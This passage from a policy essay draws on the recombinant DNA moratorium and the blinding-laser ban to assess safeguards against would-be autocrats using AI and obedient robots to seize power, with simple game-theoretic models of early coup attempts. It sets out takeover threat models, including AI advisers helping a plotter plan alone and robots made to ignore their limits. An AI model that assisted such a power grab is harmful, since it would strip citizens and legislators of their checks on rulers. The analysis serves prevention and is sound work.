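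The scientists who saw the danger could stop the work themselves. They also gave up little, since the pause lasted seven months, covered only some experiments, and did not mean abandoning the technology. Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

*Time* compared the moratorium with the physicists' effort to keep fission research secret in 1939, but a single refusal would have done much less harm in 1974. Joliot-Curie's paper gave every government the information that the other physicists were withholding. A laboratory that broke the moratorium would have created a risk from its own germs, but the restraint of the other laboratories would still have reduced the danger. It would also probably have revealed the breach by publishing its results, since scientists want credit for their work.

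Laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose federal grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost federal funding. Private companies did not face this penalty and followed the guidelines voluntarily.

The government has revised the guidelines many times, mostly to relax them, as laboratories did more experiments and the feared epidemics did not come. The success of these precautions is hard to judge, because they may have prevented an accident or there may have been little to prevent. According to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he had been right. He answered that it had been right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

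Few scientists have followed his example. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* initially identifies only one case in which researchers called a moratorium until they could meet to discuss the risks, but counts at least two after a quick search.

### Blinding lasers, 1986–1995

Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that an international Red Cross conference declare it illegal to use lasers against people. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer at the ICRC, reports that a few governments that wanted such weapons objected, and most of the others thought they were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

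To find out whether blinding laser weapons were real, the ICRC held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with laser engineers, eye specialists, psychiatrists, soldiers and lawyers. One meeting dealt with the argument that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. The doctors compared blindness with other war injuries, and the ICRC later published all the findings. In 1994 it sent out a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign.

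The United States still opposed a ban on blinding lasers in January 1995, when its delegate said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Two products then changed the debate by making it clear that the weapons were no longer science fiction and that many armies would soon have them. That spring Norinco, the Chinese arms maker that now sells the Fuxi humanoid, offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind a person up to a kilometre away.

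In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently and that it supported negotiations. The treaty conference opened in Vienna three weeks later and adopted a ban on such weapons on 13 October. The Army had cancelled its rifle laser the week before, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its own laser. The ban took effect on 30 July 1998.

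Armies gave up little under the ban because they could keep every laser they relied on. The ban does not apply to range-finders, devices that guide bombs, or lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if these accidentally blind someone. Ten states also wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The treaty therefore bans using or transferring blinding lasers, but a state could stockpile them without breaking it.

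The treaty bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind, a phrase taken from the Pentagon's announcement. The French delegation understood it to mean lasers with no other purpose. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the delegates to define it. The final text therefore covers lasers that have blinding "as one of their combat functions".

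No army has yet used blinding lasers widely in war, so the ban has never had to restrain a government that badly wanted them. Armies do use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that dazzles at one distance will permanently damage the eyes at a shorter one.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Technology | Who saw the danger | Who could act | How much they wanted it | Could others see a breach? | Did a rule survive the first real test? |
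|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | Governments at The Hague | The great powers | Little in 1899, much more by 1907 | Yes | No, most great powers had let it lapse |
| Nuclear weapons | Szilard, Franck's committee, Bush and Conant | American leaders, then Soviet leaders too | Very much | Only with inspectors inside the country | No rule existed |
| Recombinant DNA | The scientists doing the work | The same scientists and those who paid them | A great deal, but they could wait | Usually, because scientists publish | Yes, though officials loosened it |
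| Blinding lasers | Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC | Defence ministries | Little | Use yes, stockpiles no | It has not had a hard test |

Whether these efforts succeeded depended more on how much the people asked to give something up expected to lose than on how early anyone foresaw the danger. Governments had about 12 years between the first Hague conference and the first air raid from an aeroplane, and Szilard had nearly 12 between his idea of a nuclear chain reaction and Hiroshima. The biologists had a year between hearing of the danger and calling for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments.

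People giving a warning also needed something concrete to point to. Szilard's patent did not identify a material to control, and in 1986 most diplomats had never heard of blinding lasers. The best time to ban the lasers was the spring and summer of 1995, when the weapons existed but armies had not yet bought them in large numbers. Campaigners could use those few months because they had spent the previous six years collecting medical evidence and drafting proposals.

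Two of the rules were also narrow. They let biologists keep their technique and generals keep their range-finders, whereas Baruch asked two rival powers to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. A narrow rule is easier to get adopted, but it may leave people exposed to whatever it does not cover.

### The cases that nobody remembers

Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a random sample. Warnings that people heeded tend to be less well known, because the disaster doesn't happen. Far fewer people have heard of the laser ban than of Hiroshima. Some feared technologies also never arrive, whatever anyone does about them. A 1977 treaty forbids armies to use the weather as a weapon, and it may look like a success, but it probably restrained nobody, since no army has shown that it can steer a hurricane.

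Both effects can be large. Suppose people feared 20 technologies, eight of which turned out to be useless, and governments restrained four of the other 12. The true success rate among those 12 is one in three. A historian who remembers all eight that governments failed to restrain, but only one of the four they restrained, would estimate 11%. A historian who remembers every case but counts the eight useless technologies as successes would estimate 60%.

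*Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a page by the research group AI Impacts, shows how thin the record is. The group looked for past efforts that resembled early work on AI risk, in which the danger was new, few respected scientists were worried, and people acted 15 years or more in advance with little chance to learn from feedback. The page's four examples all concern nuclear weapons: Szilard's patent, his secrecy campaign, the letter that he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. Such a short list could mean that these efforts usually fail, or that hardly anybody makes them.

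Ord (2022), an Oxford researcher who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about new technologies, writes that chance plays a large part in how a technology develops, so the same events might turn out differently if they happened again. He recommends treating the bomb's history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can warn of dangers but not predict how a new technology will develop.

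### How robotic enforcement compares

Several conditions favour safeguards on robotic enforcement. People who warn about it can point to machines that already exist, such as Ukraine's armed ground robots, which Szilard could not do. The technology is at a stage most like that of blinding lasers in the early 1990s, when armies were running field tests. Police forces also have little need of armed robots, so a ban on police use would be more like the laser ban than the Baruch Plan. Armies want robots much more, and a limit on military ones would meet the resistance that ended the balloon ban.

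A brigade of robots on a city street is hard to hide, but nobody can tell by looking at them whom they obey. The American committee of 1946 faced a similar problem, because a factory making fuel for power stations looks much like one making it for bombs. It proposed putting the dangerous materials under an international authority, so that any country caught handling them alone would already be in breach. Shared update keys could work the same way. If the law banned any armed robot that a single office could update, inspectors would only need to find one such machine, not prove what its owner meant to do with it.

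The largest difference is that a rule on police robots may have to restrain the government writing it without giving that government anything in return. The Hague and laser rules also restrained the governments that wrote them, but each government benefited from the others' restraint, and that self-interest makes arms treaties possible. When the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers, it hoped to stop the spread of a weapon that could blind American soldiers. A government that gives up police robots gets no such protection, because its citizens were never going to send robots against it.

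Others inside the country would have to supply the pressure. In 1995 members of Congress, campaigners and reporters got the Pentagon to reverse its position in about eight months. They succeeded partly because the officials concerned could lose elections and budgets, and partly because those officials cared little about the weapon. A power-seeker would care a great deal about robots that obeyed him. The people best placed to insist on a rule are therefore legislators and officials who do not expect to control the robots, and they have to insist on it before anyone knows who will control them.

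Robot engineers might try to copy the biologists of 1974, who were able to stop because they did the experiments themselves. Six robot makers have already pledged not to arm their general-purpose machines. But the biologists' main customers were other biologists, and nobody was offering them military contracts to continue. Control over funding may be a more useful precedent. A parliament can refuse to fund a police force that breaks the rules on robots, much as the National Institutes of Health could refuse to fund a laboratory, but this works only if the executive still obeys the parliament.

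The laser ban's wording is also worth copying in a rule on robots, which should cover any government robot able to use force against people, even if that is only one of its functions. A rule limited to robots designed for policing would miss the general-purpose humanoid, which its maker could sell as a warehouse worker. The Pentagon announced its policy only three weeks before the conference, and its wording still shaped the definition of the banned weapon, so supporters of a rule on robots should closely check any wording that the government offers late.

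A rule on robots might also get only one test. Governments wrote new rules on the conduct of war after the First World War, though they kept them badly, and they could still negotiate over nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. If a rule on robots failed, a ruler with obedient robots might leave nobody able to write a better one. Testing the rule beforehand, with drills such as a mock order to close the legislature, therefore matters more than it did for balloons or lasers.

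## Does talking about the window make autocrats hurry?

Campaigners got blinding lasers banned by publicizing them as widely as possible. A campaign for safeguards on police and military robots would have to be just as public, so the people it aimed to stop could follow it too. They would learn that seizing power should become easier once machines can replace soldiers and police, and that other people hope to prevent this.

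A power-seeker could react by spending more on robots, which would shorten the window between AGI and robotic enforcement. Or he could try to seize power before the safeguards took effect, even though he would still need human enforcers.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a careers advice organisation, warns that publicity could give power-seekers ideas, rally opposition to safeguards, and start a scramble in which people try to take power because they think everyone else is about to. It gives no example of this happening. Because of these risks, it suggests that most readers keep the problem in mind for now and leave direct work on it to others. Its author's forum post introducing it, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, calls it an interim attempt and not a consensus view.

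### Why a side that expects to weaken may strike first

The idea that someone might strike early because time is against him comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things both sides would rather share. One of his answers is that a state gaining strength relative to another can't be held to a promise not to use that strength to demand more. The other state may therefore do better by fighting while its chances are still good. Even if it never expects an invasion, it may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

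In Fearon's model, the weakening state attacks when the power it expects to lose is large compared with the harm it would suffer in a war. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of a wider war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had no need to keep that promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism operates inside countries, including in Acemoglu and Robinson's models of coups and transitions to democracy. Someone temporarily strong will use force if his position is about to worsen so far and so fast that no believable offer can make up for it. In one of Powell's cases, where both sides are patient and fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the weakening side attacks if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise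 by more than 25 percentage points. Effective safeguards could worsen a power-seeker's prospects by more than that.

Without safeguards, however, a power-seeker's prospects improve as the robots do, and these models predict that a side whose power is growing will wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that this prediction sometimes fails, citing Germany and Japan, which were both weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

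### One power-seeker's choice

Suppose a power-seeker values success at 1, failure at −0.5 and doing nothing at 0. If his chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p − 0.5(1 − p) to him, which is positive only if p is above 1/3. His chance is 0.2 while he depends on human enforcers and will be 0.6 once he has robots. An attempt is worth −0.2 now and 0.4 later, so he waits.

If safeguards cut the later attempt's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, that attempt is worth −0.35 to the autocrat. The early attempt is still worth −0.2, because losing the later opportunity does not improve it, so he never tries.

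If failure leaves the autocrat only 0.2 worse off, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 1/6, so his 0.2 chance before robots arrive is enough. Without safeguards he still waits, because a later attempt is worth much more to him, but safeguards make trying now his best option.

| Cost of failure | Safeguards | Value of trying now | Value of trying later | What he does | Chance he takes power |
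|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | −0.2 | 0.4 | Waits for robots | 60% |
| 0.5 | Yes | −0.2 | −0.35 | Never tries | 0% |
| 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.52 | Waits for robots | 60% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.04 | −0.08 | Tries now | 20% |

Even when the safeguards provoke an early attempt, they cut the autocrat's chance of taking power from 60% to 20%. The public is better off as long as a failed attempt does less harm than a successful one, which is usually the case. But the partly failed coup of July 1936 started the Spanish Civil War, which killed hundreds of thousands of people and ended in a dictatorship.

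The best protection against an early attempt is to keep the consequences of failure severe. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, spent two years in prison and won the presidency in 1998, so failure did him little lasting harm. AI could reduce a plotter's risk further. A plotter today has to recruit people, any of whom might inform on him, whereas AI advisers would let him plan alone unless their makers had built them to refuse or raise an alarm. Reducing the early chance of success also helps. If better training in refusing unlawful orders cut that chance from 0.2 to 0.15, the early attempt would no longer be worth making.

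Safeguards can also provoke an attempt by threatening what a leader already has. If he expects the new rules to end in his prosecution, doing nothing might be worth −0.3 to him instead of 0. Even if a failed attempt is worth −0.5, trying is then better for him whenever the chance of success is above about 13%. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength, and that the European powers used to let rivals make compensating gains for the same reason. Reformers could let a leader keep his office, his money and his freedom, and point out that shared control of the robots would protect him from his successors.

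Timing also matters, because a power-seeker's chance of success would probably rise gradually. If it rose by ten points a year, from 20% in the first year to 60% in the fifth, and failure were half as bad for him as success was good, an attempt would first be worthwhile in the third year, at 40%. Safeguards in force by then would stop him. If everyone knew they would take effect only in the fifth year, he would try in the fourth, at 50%, so safeguards this late would mostly change the date of the attempt.

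### Leaders who want to get there first

In an online discussion of Forethought's study, one commenter imagined how a cynical leader might respond to it. The leader would put his own allies in charge of AI companies and move against people he disliked, so that anyone who did seize power would be on his side. He might also race China harder. The commenter offered this as something to consider and did not endorse it.

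The reply was that this amounts to staging a coup before somebody else does. Only one person or a small group can win that way, and allies often turn on each other, so it is better to work with everyone else to prevent any coup. A commenter agreed but doubted that leaders would see this, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept installing and supporting dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

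A warning has started a race before. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme, although Germany never came close to building a bomb.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing towards superintelligence and argues there is a significant risk that one will attack another to stop it from developing superintelligence. Police robots should add little to that risk, because they mainly threaten people in the country that owns them.

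Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours, raised a more fatalistic reason to join the scramble. If stopping one group only leaves the opportunity to the next, perhaps people should help the right group take power. Davidson replied that people who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic, and so would make worse dictators than someone picked at random. He also thinks society could close off the opportunity, because a plotter would find it very hard to get an obedient AI once all the powerful AI systems refuse to help build one. Wiblin worried that developers might have only a couple of years to agree on rules to ensure this and were not on track to do so in time.

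A campaign can also help one contender by weakening another. According to 80,000 Hours, closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company executive to seize power but easier for a government official. Campaigners who warn only about company bosses may therefore win the support of a president who wants more power for himself.

### Not knowing who will hold power

The uncertainty that gives leaders a reason to accept safeguards also gives them a reason to support a ban on anyone seizing power. Forethought borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold.

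The strength of this argument depends on each contender's chance of winning. If a contender values ruling alone at 3, losing his present position at −1 and keeping it under a ban at 0, he prefers the ban as long as his chance of winning is below 1/4. With ten equal contenders, each has a 10% chance and the scramble has an expected value of −0.6 for each, so they should all support the ban.

The ten might reject the ban if they are overconfident. If each thinks his chance is 30%, they will all reject it, although their chances cannot add up to 300%. Fearon describes a similar mistake before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, but Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise and lost the war.

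Publicity could make contenders less confident by showing each one how many rivals he has. It could also reach them while their chances are still low. A CEO who thinks he has a 5% chance of ending up in control has good reason to support a ban in public, and reversing his position later would embarrass him and alert his rivals.

Davidson told Wiblin that the most convincing overall reason to think a small group probably won't seize power is that power is still widely spread, people can see the danger coming, and almost everyone would lose from a takeover. Inside AI companies, too, most employees don't want a few colleagues to control everything. He still wouldn't put the chance of a tiny group taking over the United States below 1%, and Wiblin thought it was a fair bit higher.

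A common front needs supporters who know what they are trying to prevent. Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that oversight often comes only after people have recognised an extreme danger. They say that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control, and that pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations led to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought people could more easily identify the evils they must avoid than the good they hope to achieve. People who disagree about most of politics could still agree that nobody should own an army of obedient machines.

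The biological weapons treaty is a mixed precedent. Fear helped get governments to sign it, but the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. Kritski and Almeida also warn that describing AI as a race may increase the risks each side wants to avoid.

### What autocrats already know

Warnings about the window can make autocrats hurry only if autocrats learn something new from them. Rulers have always known that their soldiers might turn on them, and many have chosen their guards accordingly. The argument that robots would reduce this risk is also public. Human Rights Watch made it in 2012, and Hill and Gerras repeated it in 2024 in an online journal of the US Army War College, which foreign governments can read.

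Hill and Gerras give two other reasons for Russia and China to want military AI. Both countries' working-age populations are shrinking, which will make recruits scarcer, and both fear falling behind the United States. These reasons would apply even to an autocrat who had never worried about mutiny.

An autocrat cannot hurry very much. Robots that can reliably search a flat or arrest someone do not exist yet, so he can only fund research and factories. Governments are already doing that because of the war in Ukraine and competition with each other. Publicity may add to that spending, but the effect would be hard to detect.

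Announcing a deadline is riskier, because it gives an autocrat new information. In May 2020 the United States announced that it would cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology, but left 120 days before the rule fully applied. Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. If democracies ban their companies from selling police robots to dictators, the ban should take effect the day they announce it.

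Elected leaders may learn more from the publicity than dictators do. Presidents in stable democracies have probably never had to ask which units would obey them if they closed the legislature, and a few might like the idea of machines that always obey. But legislators, journalists and voters in those countries can act on the same warning, while a dictator's subjects may never hear it.

Keeping quiet would also rule out most of the safeguards. Legislators cannot openly debate a law without explaining what it is for, and soldiers cannot train on an unpublished list of forbidden acts. In the example where the penalty for failure is 0.5, suppose that silence brings no safeguards and leaves the power-seeker with a 60% chance of success. Publicity helps him prepare, which raises his chance to 70% if the safeguards fail to pass, but he never tries if they pass. Publicity then reduces the danger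 if the safeguards have more than a one-in-seven chance of passing. If the penalty is only 0.2, the safeguards provoke an early attempt with a 20% chance of success, so they need more than a one-in-five chance of passing for publicity to reduce the danger.

### What to publish and what to hold back

80,000 Hours suggests working on things that power-seekers would find hard to misuse. Audits and transparency rules are harder to misuse than a detailed account of how someone could take over a country. 80,000 Hours also prefers less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", which is sensible if reformers need the support of people who are already powerful.

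The public needs to know that a soldier's refusal can restrain a ruler, that machines could remove this restraint, and what rules could replace it. Publishing the rules also helps deter plotters, because a general who knows that five bodies share the machines' update keys may never start planning.

Other facts help an attacker more than a defender, such as how many machines it would take to hold a particular capital, which of its garrison commanders would stand aside, or what wording makes a certain robot ignore its limits. Testers have to look for some of these weaknesses, and should tell whoever can fix them before telling everyone else.

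The government should not be the only one to know about a weakness, because its leader may be the person most able to exploit it. Forethought recommends that AI companies make as much as possible public about what their systems can do, how people use them and what safeguards they have. Where that would be dangerous, it recommends publishing redacted versions and sharing the full information with several groups, including expert bodies, legislators from every major party and many of the companies' own employees. Independent auditors would check that the redactions were justified. Armies could handle flaws in their robots the same way.

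Warnings can also be too vague, since legislators are unlikely to fund protection against a danger that nobody can describe. Forethought's study describes routes to a coup in general terms, and a made-up case, such as robots closing a parliament on the night before a vote, gives legislators something concrete to prepare for. A plotter would learn little from such a case that he could not work out for himself. But a list of real brigades near a parliament that would move on one officer's order should stay with the people responsible for fixing that weakness until each brigade needs a second approval to move.
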